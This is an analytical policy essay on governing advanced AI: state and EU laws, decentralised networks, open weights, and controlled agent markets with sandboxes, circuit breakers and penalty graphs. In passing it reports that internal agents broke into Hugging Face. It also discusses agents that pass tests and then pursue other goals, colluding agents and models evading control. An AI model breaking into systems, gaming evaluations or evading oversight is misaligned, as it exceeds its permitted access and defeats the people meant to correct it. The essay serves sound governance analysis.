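The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for a first violation in Illinois. The developer would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the Illinois fine, which is one reason to make companies publish what they do.

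Regulators also differ in whether they can stop a model. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and can fine it for refusing. The Illinois statute provides for fines but doesn't give regulators the power to stop a model. New York bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. However, the statement identifies the company and its owners and doesn't involve a judgement on the model's safety. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York's governor is considering additions to the law, including a mechanism to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control.

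New York has nevertheless been preparing to enforce its current law. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and the registration portal is already open, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### What the texts say about other AI systems

The three state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk that fits emergent harm badly. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident involving a frontier model". It also applies only if the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

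Suppose hospitals use purchasing agents built on several companies' models. A drug runs short, and every agent orders extra to protect its own hospital's patients. Supplies run out, and over the next month 60 patients die at hospitals that ordered too late. No agent committed a crime or escaped control, so the deaths would fall outside the definition however many there were. They would also be hard to describe as a single incident. No developer would have to report them, because the state laws' list of reportable incidents is based largely on the same ideas.

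The state laws come closest to addressing interaction in an exception for harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Other AI systems are software, so the exception implies that a developer does have to consider combined harm when its model contributes materially. But the harm must still result from one of the three kinds of conduct. If one company's agent finds a weakness in a bank's network and another company's agent exploits it, the definition could cover the result, but it wouldn't cover the example of the hospitals.

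An earlier version of New York's law came closer to addressing interactions. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes testing procedures that had to consider a model's "combination with other software" and its use to create another frontier model. The replacement bill (New York State Senate, 2026) lists neither among the things a framework must describe. It largely follows California's wording, which makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states but removes a possible basis for testing interactions.

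SB 813 contains nothing on dealings between AI systems. The four commitments in the Accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, don't mention them either, but one would partly cover them. It requires each company to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and those systems include the ones that run other companies' agents. The commitment would cover an agent that breaks into a rival's servers, but not one that sends a rival's agent a misleading offer through the ordinary channel.

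The EU's AI Act goes further in some places. It requires technical documentation for high-risk systems to describe how a system interacts with outside hardware or software, "including with other AI systems". Its preamble says that providers of general-purpose models should consider "the effects of interaction and tool use". Its definition of a serious incident includes one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, so the hospital deaths might be reportable in Europe. However, the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. An AI system doesn't need those capabilities to order too much of a drug, so a provider could reasonably leave that risk out of its assessment.

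The Code of Practice is the most explicit of these texts. Signatories agree to consider a model's tendencies when they identify risks, and the listed tendencies include "colluding", miscoordinating or conflicting with other AI models or systems. The Code doesn't prescribe a test in which several companies' agents interact, and each signatory assesses only its own model.

### The objection that each developer is examined alone

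Supervision of this kind could miss harm that no single developer causes. Each company tests its own models, writes its own framework and hires its own auditor. The Accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". In the hospital case, every company could meet that responsibility. The auditors would find nothing wrong, because each agent acted sensibly for its own hospital. The shortage appears only when somebody looks at all the orders together.

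The laws are better suited to interactions between agents inside one company. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. A developer that runs thousands of its own agents can look at how they behave together, and an auditor in Illinois can ask for the records. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. Agents with different owners are harder to supervise this way.

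Supporters can reply that legislators could extend the existing reporting system. They could drop the word "single" from the definition and add harm from the combined behaviour of several AI systems to the list of reportable incidents. Illinois's emergency management agency could propose such changes, since it must report every year from 2029 and may recommend updates to the Act. A state office that receives reports from every developer and from members of the public is also well placed to notice when two companies have reported different parts of the same event.

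This is a good reply for incidents that developers can recognise. If agents from two companies attack the same network, both developers may find traces in their records, and a few more lines on the reporting form would help the state connect them. In the hospital case, pharmacists and suppliers are the most likely to notice a problem. They may report it to the state, but as users of AI they have no duty to, and a developer might see only a series of ordinary orders. Covering such cases would therefore mean extending the duty to report to some of the firms that operate agents, which is a larger change than adding lines to a form. Public reporting wouldn't solve this either, because the states publish only anonymised and aggregated information, which may leave out who was dealing with whom.

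Audits would need larger changes. An auditor in Illinois has a right to one developer's documents, and that developer may restrict note-taking and copying and insist on confidentiality. These limits protect trade secrets, but they would also make it hard for two companies' auditors to compare findings. A more promising extension is a joint test, in which several companies supply agents and an independent body watches them trade, negotiate or share a resource. For the hospital case, the body could simulate a drug shortage and count the agents' orders.

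Some bodies that might organise such tests already exist or soon will. California's SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The Accord's signatories have promised to meet and set standards. New York has founded a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems independently and help review the frameworks companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). None of these bodies has a specific duty to test how different companies' agents behave together, and even a joint test would cover only the combinations its designers thought of.

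### Whether the states could make these changes

Congress might take the decision away from the states through pre-emption, under which federal law displaces state law. By early December 2026, however, no federal statute had overridden the states' frontier laws.

The main proposal began in June as a 269-page discussion draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that it would require licensed auditors to check large developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The fine for a single violation could therefore reach $365 million in a year, enough to matter to a large developer. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Its sponsors later split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026)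 describes the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, which covers frameworks, incident reports and independent verification. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States would need to impose such obligations to make developers cover interactions. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. The full text had not appeared by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

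The argument for one national law is mostly about cost and consistency. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that states could adopt different definitions of AI products and that smaller businesses would suffer most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states can try different approaches, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that all the panellists wanted greater oversight. Agents interact across state borders, which favours a common rule for those interactions, but nobody yet knows what the rule should be, and that is a reason to let several states experiment.

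The politics have shifted towards the states. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may still act faster than Congress. If a floor becomes law, Illinois could probably keep its annual audits and add joint tests to them, provided that whoever applies the law accepts the tests as "more protective" and not as a separate kind of obligation. Even the July wording leaves states free to make rules for deployers and users, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. A state could therefore require hospitals that run purchasing agents to keep records of what those agents order and from whom.

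## The case for many systems that no one controls

A single project and a few supervised companies would both leave a small number of people in charge of the most capable AI. Supporters of decentralised AI see this as the main danger. They want many systems with different owners or no owner, and laws that govern how people use AI rather than who may build it. In the Millennium Project's survey, respondents rated AGI that no one owns about as highly as most of the more centralised models.

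The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues in his 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that an open, decentralised network is the safest route to AGI. Vitalik Buterin argues more broadly in *d/acc* (2025) for spreading out power while improving everyone's defences.

Goertzel and Buterin both have a commercial interest in the subject. Goertzel is chief executive of SingularityNET, which is building a decentralised AI network, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI*. He writes in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* that the network's main creators will have a privileged position for a while and will be able to profit from it. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without a central operator), and wants AI agents to use it for payments (Coinspeaker, 2026). Their forecasts therefore deserve the same caution as those of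 companies that sell closed models.

### Tyranny, smaller failures and inevitability

Advocates often merge the claims that dispersing AI prevents tyranny, that it makes failures smaller, and that nobody can stop it anyway. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, dispersal might be inevitable and still make catastrophes more likely.

In support of the claim about tyranny, Goertzel argues that a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state pursues its own dominance, whereas a network would serve a mix of its participants' aims. Buterin adds that central authorities can cause the risks they are supposed to manage. He cites Covid, where government-funded research may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne.

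Buterin has since criticised a strategy in which safety-minded companies get ahead, push for a worldwide halt and later share the gains. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, published on 1 December 2026, he argues that if several companies adopt the strategy, each may treat the others' progress as a threat, and they will race one another. He also objects that their plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries and include no enforceable way to share them worldwide.

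However, Buterin doesn't think dispersal is enough. Where attacking is easier than defending, many independent powers would face a constant risk of catastrophe, and someone could offer to protect everyone and then stay in charge permanently. He thinks some supporters of decentralised AI neglect this. His programme, "d/acc", would speed up technologies that help defenders, such as secure software, air filtering and quick vaccine production. On this account, dispersal prevents tyranny only while defence is fairly easy. Dispersal might also fail if progress comes as a sudden leap, because, as Goertzel says, whoever is first could then control the whole future.

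Spreading AGI across many systems could make some failures smaller. A mistake in one dominant system affects everyone who relies on it. In a varied network, other parts could keep working while thousands of people found and repaired the fault. Goertzel compares this to an immune system. The argument is plausible when the harm depends on how many people use the faulty system.

Dispersing AI among many holders doesn't protect against harm that any one of them could cause alone. Suppose 1,000 groups each have an AI capable of helping to cause a catastrophe, and each group has a 0.1% chance of causing one in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a single holder, it would be 0.1%. In this example, dispersal makes catastrophes far more frequent without making them smaller.

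Goertzel takes this problem seriously, and imagines a group that uses an AI a tenth as capable as the global network to make a deadly pathogen, then waits in a bunker while it spreads. He replies that secrecy in large companies wouldn't give robust protection either, because of espionage and reverse engineering. That is true, but theft usually gives a system to only a few more holders, far fewer than publication would.

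The claim that nobody can prevent dispersal depends mainly on what hardware AGI needs. Goertzel's AI software, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that improve by a kind of evolution. He intends it to run on ordinary computers in many places. If it led to AGI, inspectors would have no giant data centre to watch, and a treaty limiting large training runs would not cover it. But he is predicting what will happen if his team succeeds, which isn't yet evidence against treaties that rely on monitoring data centres.

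Buterin expects that anything a supercomputer can do will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. This looks optimistic for training. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, or 243-fold in five years, so a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would still take about 400 of the same chips. Better chips would lower that number, but probably not to one laptop. Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it.

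Even if Buterin is right, five years is a useful delay. He agrees, and suggests a way for governments to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed a weekly authorisation. The signatures would apply to every such chip, so nobody could quietly exempt an army's chips. This safeguard is surprisingly centralised for a decentralist to propose, because any one of the three bodies could halt most advanced AI by refusing to sign. Buterin would turn to it only if convinced that liability rules were too weak.

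### How a decentralised network is meant to work

SingularityNET plans to combine Hyperon with a blockchain, ASI:Chain, and with processors that community members own. Tokens are meant to coordinate the work. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) describes such tokens as cryptographic assets designed to power decentralised AI platforms and services. Goertzel's team is still rolling out ASI:Chain, so much of what follows describes a design rather than a working system.

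Developers contribute models and other programs to the network, and hardware owners contribute computing power. Suppose a biologist asks the network why one strain of fruit fly outlives another. One agent could search the literature, a second could analyse the flies' genes, and a third could combine the results, all on different people's machines. The biologist would pay in tokens, and a program on the blockchain could divide the payment among the contributors. Coinspeaker describes similar plans for Ethereum, where agents would pay one another, post security deposits and settle disputes without a central intermediary. Strangers have a reason to trust an agent if its operator would lose the deposit for cheating.

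Part of the network decides which step of reasoning comes next and which machine carries it out. Goertzel calls this part inference control and considers it one of the network's most valuable, because it would learn from reasoning in many fields. A thief who copied it might be able to build a dangerous AGI with only a small part of the network. Goertzel therefore wants to divide it among many machines by secret sharing.

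To hide the number 7 by secret sharing, for example, a programmer can choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give three machines one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two machines can work out the line from their points and find the 7, but one machine can't, because a line through its point could cross the axis anywhere. More complicated curves can raise the number of machines required to 20 or 200. Another technique, secure multiparty computation, lets the machines calculate the next step from their shares without putting the secret back together.

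Encryption takes a lot of computing power, so most reasoning would run without it. The number of machines that have to agree would rise with the risk. The fruit fly question might need no special approval, while one that could help someone make a weapon would need approval from a broad group of machines and a governance review. For safety, Goertzel requires that nothing an attacker could steal or rebuild with a given budget and amount of time be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, though the whole network may be.

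Goertzel lists several weaknesses in this scheme. An attacker could watch the network's answers for a long time and train an imitation on them. Careless logging could expose the secret. The protection would be weak at first, before the network had accumulated much worth protecting. The scheme also would not by itself stop an authorised group from asking for something harmful.

Each operator can switch off their own machine, the required group can refuse a task, and the governance layer can revoke permissions. Nobody can stop the whole network, because the remaining machines can keep running. But the group's power to refuse dangerous tasks gives it some control, which makes the network closer to what Reid and colleagues call federated governance. A legislature could put duties on the group's members if it could identify them.

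### Votes and large token holders

Participants would also vote on changes to the network's rules. If each token carries one vote, the people with the most money have the most say, and low turnout makes this worse. When holders of only 10% of the tokens vote, someone with slightly more than 5% of all tokens can decide the result alone. This would concentrate power again, in people the public can't vote out.

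Goertzel admits that large token holders can capture this kind of voting, and calls the problem unsolved. He proposes giving weight to reputation as well as tokens, spreading participation widely, and setting constitutional limits on what a majority can do.

Reducing the weight of large holdings works only if the network can detect when one person holds several accounts. If each account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, someone with 10,000 tokens in one account has 100 votes. Splitting the tokens evenly among 100 accounts would give them 10 votes per account, or 1,000 in total. Goertzel's scheme for protecting the network has the same weakness, since an attacker who can create enough fake participants can approve a dangerous task. Constitutional limits are probably a better protection because they restrict even a fake majority, although the founders are likely to have the most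 influence in setting them.

Supporters of open-source software also reply that dissatisfied members can leave with a copy of the code and start again. That threat restrains the leaders of many software projects. Goertzel's design weakens it, however, because he deliberately makes it hard for anyone who copies the code, whether a thief or an honest dissident, to reproduce what the network can do.

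### Law applied to uses

Decentralists think the law should mostly regulate harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, hacking or making weapons, rather than the models themselves. Governments would also help strengthen the systems attackers might target. Outsiders would inspect AI directly, and a network's participants would set its internal rules.

Buterin doubts that lawmakers can write lasting rules about AI models. His example is SB 1047, a failed California bill from 2024 that would have covered models costing over $100 million to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, soon trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, and the costs of newer models were shifting from training to running them. He also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

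Open inspection would replace some of the work auditors do under Illinois's law. Goertzel says people can read Hyperon's chains of reasoning but have to infer an ordinary language model's goals from its behaviour. However, secret sharing would hide the details of inference control, which he considers especially valuable. Outsiders could check records of who approved a task and cryptographic proofs about parts of the process, but not read the whole controller.

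To see who would act against a harmful use, suppose a criminal pays a decentralised network to attack hospitals. The network's agents take over a university's poorly protected servers and use them to lock the patient records of every hospital in a region. The criminal then demands a ransom.

| Who acts | What they could do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Arrest the criminal for hacking and extortion | The criminal may be anonymous or abroad |
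| Hospitals | Restore the records from backups and sue | They may not find anyone who can pay |
| The website that sold access to the network | Block the customer and give payment records to the police | The criminal may have connected directly |
| The agents' developers | Release a safer version | Operators can keep running the old one |
| Owners of the network's machines | Switch off their own machines | The agents can move to other machines |
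| Participants who vote | Refuse similar tasks and revoke the customer's access | A vote may take longer than the attack |
| The university | Disconnect and repair its servers | It may not notice the intrusion |

The police and the hospitals could act under existing law, whoever built the agents, but perhaps nobody would have to pay. If the criminal disappears and no website sold the access, the hospitals have no one obvious to sue, because each machine owner may have done only a small and apparently harmless part of the work.

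Buterin would put liability first on users, who decide what the AI does. Because some users will be anonymous or too poor to pay, he would also consider holding liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. For catastrophic harm, he suggests adding the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. A university whose servers were taken over would then have to pay something even though it was also a victim. That seems harsh, but it would give the university a strong reason to secure its servers beforehand. This is probably the best reply to the objection that nobody is accountable for a system without an owner, because the university can be identified and made to pay even if the network can't.

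Buterin also thinks it reasonable for the law to put public duties on people who control what they build and to leave alone those who don't. This principle could make the problem worse, because a developer could escape the duties by giving up control just when somebody might need to stop the system. Legislators could reduce this incentive by holding developers responsible for releasing a system that nobody can stop.

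### Models that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is the simplest way to disperse AI, since it needs no blockchain or voting. People can run an open-weight model without permission, and no company can cut them off later. EconoTimes reports that Buterin sympathises with companies that publish weights, because countries and institutions would otherwise depend on a few firms. This dependence exists even inside the US. Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2* describes how the White House used emergency powers in 2026 to stall the release of advanced models, which it couldn't have done with models people had already downloaded.

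The same fact is the main argument against publication. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't recall it, and anyone who has the weights can train away its safety restrictions. Responding to supporters of open weights who opposed the FRONTIER Act, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can both let anyone publish any model whatever the circumstances and deal with catastrophic risks. This is a strong objection to a law that covers only uses, because punishing the user afterwards won't help much if the use has killed a large part of the population.

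Governments could only partly restrict published models. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #178* that in July 2026 the White House considered banning Chinese open models from the US, which he thought would be unwise. A ban could stop American cloud companies from offering the models, but it would not delete the copies on private computers or in other countries.

Supporters can reply that closed models are dangerous too. Mowshowitz also describes how agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent the break-in, but it meant one company could shut the agents down. A better reply is that defenders need capable models too, to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. A developer could give defenders a head start by delaying publication. This would work reasonably well for software, which people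 can repair quickly, but much less well for pathogens, because nobody can recall a released virus.

The decentralists disagree about open weights. Goertzel considers an uncoordinated collection of opaque open-weight models unsafe because they are easy to misuse and hard to inspect. Buterin has suggested a compromise, a "transparent sandbox" that would keep parts of a model's weights in different countries so that no organisation held all of them. People could use the model but not copy it. However, the countries could agree to withdraw it, so users would lose some of the independence that makes open weights attractive.

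### The comparison with the internet

Goertzel expects AGI to be global and complex, much like the internet, and too big for any one country to contain. The internet shows that a very large system can work without a single owner. Thousands of separately owned networks exchange data because they follow the same technical standards, and a failure in one usually leaves the others working.

However, companies own the internet's cables and data centres, and users depend heavily on a few cloud providers that host a large share of websites. Standards bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force publish the common protocols, and a non-profit, ICANN, coordinates domain names. A court can't switch off the internet, but it can order a company to disable a fraudulent site's domain name or order internet providers to block the site. This makes the fraud harder, though the fraudster may return under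 another name.

A decentralised AI network would probably have similar weak points. Its participants would need chips, electricity and internet connections, and many would use a commercial website to reach the network or an exchange to buy tokens. Regulators could put duties on those businesses, and courts have already had to consider software that nobody owns. The comparison therefore suggests that the law can reach a decentralised system, and that power can concentrate again in the services around an open network.

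The internet also had an easier set of rules to agree on. Its basic standards largely enforce themselves, because a computer that sends data in the wrong format can't communicate with the others. A rule against helping to attack hospitals lacks this enforcement, because a machine that breaks it can still exchange messages with the rest of the network, and may earn more than the machines that follow it.

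## The case for regulating the exchanges between agents

The fourth position accepts that AI agents will have many owners and would regulate what passes between them. Messages, payments, shared data and delegated tasks would go through channels that somebody could record, slow down or close. Supporters want to build enforcement into the systems where agents interact, because rules against harmful exchanges need some means of enforcement.

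In the example of the hospitals and the scarce drug, a shared purchasing platform that handled all the orders would let its operator see total demand jump and hold each hospital to its normal order. The operator wouldn't need to know how any of the agents works.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of this position in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They work at Google DeepMind, and Google could gain from the markets they describe because it has developed a protocol for communication between agents. Their plan is meant for a future network of agents, much larger and more closely connected than today's.

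### Patchwork AGI

The plan to regulate exchanges between agents starts from the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which is that general ability may first appear in a group of agents that individually lack it. In that case, the group could go untested even if every developer tested its own agent properly.

The economic argument for the hypothesis is that most tasks don't need the best model. Suppose a company has 100,000 invoices to sort. A frontier model costs 10 cents per invoice, and a small specialised model does the job nearly as well for 1 cent. The company will probably pay $1,000 instead of $10,000, and keep the frontier model for the few disputed invoices. If most firms make similar choices, the economy will have many cheap specialised models, and software that sends each task to a suitable one. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe AGI as a "state of affairs" in a mature economy of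 agents. They add that agents should coordinate more easily than people, because they exchange information quickly, may be copies of one model, and can all report to one coordinator without layers of managers.

This is a good argument that there will be many agents, but a weaker one that general ability will appear in groups first. If a frontier model could do every task, but at a high price, that model would already be AGI, and the specialists would only make the work cheaper.

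To show how skills combine, Tomašev and colleagues describe four agents producing a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A turns the results into a summary. No single agent in the example could have produced the report. The example illustrates how a patchwork would work, but it doesn't establish that one is needed, because a single agent with a search tool and the ability to run code could now do all of these steps.

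Some of the evidence about the limits of single models is also out of date. Tomašev and colleagues write that most models can't complete software tasks of more than three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. As single models improve, a group has fewer gaps to fill, so a patchwork is less likely to be the first AGI. Groups of very capable agents would still need rules, and the plan covers them too.

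A patchwork of agents could form slowly, as the agents gain skills, or suddenly, if someone introduces much better software for dividing tasks among them. The speed also depends on how cheaply firms can connect their agents. The Model Context Protocol, from the AI company Anthropic, links agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol links them to one another. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) lists two more agent protocols, and reports that a group at the World Wide Web Consortium still considers the lack of standard protocols one of the main challenges. If connecting agents becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than the safeguards.

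It might not be obvious when a patchwork AGI had formed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. Observers could also measure how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and look for stable clusters of agents with heavy traffic between them, which might be turning into "intelligence cores". These signs would be hard to use today, because observers would need to see most of the network and know what each agent can do alone. Heavy traffic could also come from something as ordinary as a busy payment service.

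### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose a controlled market for agents with four layers of defence:

- **Market design** sets the terms of every exchange, such as who may enter, what they pay and when trading stops.
- **Baseline safety** covers each agent. Before it enters, it has to resist manipulation, stop when an authorised person tells it to, and run in its own restricted software environment.
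- **Monitoring** looks for trouble that the rules missed. Independent overseers and automated systems watch the market, deliberately attack it to find weaknesses, and use its records to work out why something failed.
- **Outside regulation** supplies liability rules, technical standards, insurance, limits on any one group's power, and agreements between countries.

The layers protect the market best if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both rely on the same commercial model and the same trick fools it each time, 10% get through. Shared failures are a danger because Reid and colleagues expect many organisations to depend on the same few models.

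### Identity, deposits, circuit breakers and sandboxes

Suppose a hospital wants to enter its purchasing agent in such a market. The agent first gets a cryptographic identity, which consists of a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that the market lists in a directory. It signs each message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the message came from that agent. The directory also ties the key to the hospital's verified legal identity. Any agents that the purchasing agent creates are tied to the hospital as well. An investigator who finds a fraudulent order can then trace it to an organisation that can be taken to court.

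The hospital's name doesn't have to be public. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare identity for agents to car licence plates, and suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only when someone has a legal reason to ask. They are more cautious than Tomašev and colleagues, who require a verified owner for entry. Less anonymity can expose whistleblowers, and attackers would learn from a leak which agents are worth targeting. Someone could also steal an agent's key and act in the hospital's name.

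The agent then registers a role, which determines its permissions. A purchasing agent could place orders and read suppliers' prices but not open patients' records.

An agent pays a deposit into an escrow account, from which neither side can withdraw, before it takes on a task with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to whoever was harmed or into an insurance pool. The right amount is hard to set because $100 won't deter an agent that could steal $1,000, and large deposits would keep small firms out. Deposits also don't address the drug shortage, because none of the hospitals' agents was malicious or negligent.

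A circuit breaker suits the shortage better. The market would continuously track measures such as the number of transactions between agents, the share of computing power that one group is using, and the rate at which agents create new tools. When a measure passed its limit, the market could first raise the cost of each transaction or limit how often the fastest agents can make requests. If that failed, it could pause all non-essential activity until analysts had worked out what was happening. Stock exchanges already use automatic halts, but a market that supplies hospitals would have to be more careful with them, because a complete halt would leave every hospital without the drug. A cap on each hospital's orders would help to share it out.

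All of this would take place in a sandbox, an environment separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. A completely closed sandbox would be the safest, but agents inside it couldn't buy anything real. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer a "permeable" one, in which the operator defines and monitors every channel in or out. The purchasing agent might read prices through an approved connection and need a person's approval before an order leaves the market. The sandbox would also have internal barriers. For example, an agent that runs code could reach one that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway.

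### A fee for redundant data

Fees could discourage behaviour that is harmful but not worth banning. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with near-copies of existing entries makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, but bears none of the harm. They suggest charging agents a fee for each entry they submit, based partly on how similar it is to verified material already in the database. An entry that is 95% redundant would incur a high fee, and a new, verifiable one would incur a low fee.

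Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. It makes whoever causes a harm pay roughly what the harm costs everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues don't give a formula, but a simple one would multiply the redundant share of an entry by the cost that a fully redundant entry imposes on other agents. If that cost is 20 cents in extra searching, an entry that is 95% redundant would cost 19 cents to submit, and one that is 10% redundant would cost 2 cents. An agent that expects to gain 5 cents from either entry would submit only the second. The tax discourages repetition without banning it, since an agent can still submit the first entry if it expects to gain more than 19 cents.

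The harm is difficult to measure. If two laboratories independently find the same side effect of a drug, the second report may be 95% similar to the first, but it makes the finding much more credible. The fee would discourage such reports, which doctors need. An invented side effect would be completely new, so a fee based only on similarity would be low. An agent could also reword old material until it looked original. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable, and say that each kind of problem would need its own way of estimating what information is worth. A legislature could probably authorise a fee like this, but could hardly write the formula into a statute.

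A small tax on every transaction would be much easier to define. It would make flooding other agents with thousands of offers expensive, but it would also tax useful exchanges.

### Shared infrastructure for agents

Chan and colleagues compare training an agent to training a driver. Just as trained drivers still need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, trained agents need external systems that shape how they deal with others. These systems need not belong to a single market. Besides identity, Chan and colleagues examine several other systems and their weaknesses.

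| System | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Tell others which tools an agent has or how it handles private data | Some claims are very hard to verify, and certifiers may be careless |
| Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic apart from people's, so that a service can shut out agents in an emergency and stay open to people | Agents may use the ordinary website instead |
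| Oversight layers | Flag risky actions so that a person or another system can reject them | People ignore warnings that come too often |
| Commitment devices | Enforce promises between agents, for example by holding payments in escrow | Agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders |
| Incident reports | Let agents and people report harm that other agents cause | Attackers can send floods of false reports |
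| Rollbacks | Reverse an action, such as a mistaken payment | Nobody can reverse a physical injury, and users may become careless |

A firm that adds an oversight layer or a rollback benefits at once, even if no other firm adds one. An agent's identity is useful only if other parties recognise it, and a channel for agents is of little use if most agents avoid it. The case for a legal requirement is therefore strongest for identity and channels. Lawmakers may also have to require rollbacks, because merchants dislike sales that a customer can undo. Chan and colleagues point out that US law already gives consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

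### Penalties that make obedience pay

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, focus on enforcement. They doubt that training can guarantee good behaviour, since a capable agent may pass its tests and then pursue other goals. They therefore propose changing what the agent gains from breaking a rule.

Their main tool is a "governance graph", a public chart of the states an agent can be in and the events that move it between them. In one version, a first violation moves an agent from "active" to "warning", a second to "fined" and a third to "suspended". Good behaviour can return it to "active". A machine-readable rulebook lists what is forbidden. One program, the "oracle", checks the agents' actions and messages against the rulebook, and another, the "controller", imposes the penalties.

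If the oracle catches every violation, a penalty larger than the gain from breaking a rule makes obedience the better choice. An agent that could make an extra $5 by cheating a customer would end up $1 worse off if the penalty were $6. If the oracle catches only one violation in ten, the penalty has to be more than $50, because the agent pays it only a tenth of the time. The same calculation applies to deposits. Penalties work poorly on an agent that wants to achieve one thing and doesn't care what happens to it afterwards.

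Pierucci and colleagues argue that checking a set of rules takes much less work than checking a population of agents. Two agents that are safe separately may behave badly together, so an inspector of 1,000 agents would have to examine each one and all 499,500 pairs. With a governance graph, the inspector checks the rules once, and software tracks which state each agent is in.

The saving is probably smaller than this suggests. To set a high enough penalty, the designer has to know how much agents could gain by working together, which requires studying their interactions. A monitor that looks for collusion also has to compare agents with one another. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that designing the graph is hard. A graph with only "active" and "suspended" states may punish a small pricing error as severely as a deliberate cartel. More states allow fairer penalties, but a graph with four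 states can have up to 16 transitions, each with its own trigger, penalty and waiting period.

### Licensed private regulators

Somebody also has to write these technical rules and keep them up to date. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require companies to buy regulation from private regulators that the government has licensed. The government would set the results it wants, and the regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. An earlier version of the paper (2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, for which a government could set a maximum accident rate and suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients exceeded it. Regulators could then attract clients by finding cheaper ways to prevent accidents, but not by accepting more of them.

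Tomašev and colleagues suggest enforcing standards for agent markets in this way. The government could, for example, set a maximum number of fraudulent transactions per million. But if each company chose its own regulator, each regulator would see only its own clients, like Illinois's auditors. Licensing one regulator for each marketplace would make more sense, because that regulator could see both sides of an exchange.

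Licensing regulators works only if the government can measure their results. Cars make millions of trips, so a bad regulator's accident figures will soon look worse than a good one's. A catastrophe that happens once in 50 years gives the government almost nothing to compare, so a careless regulator could keep its licence for decades.

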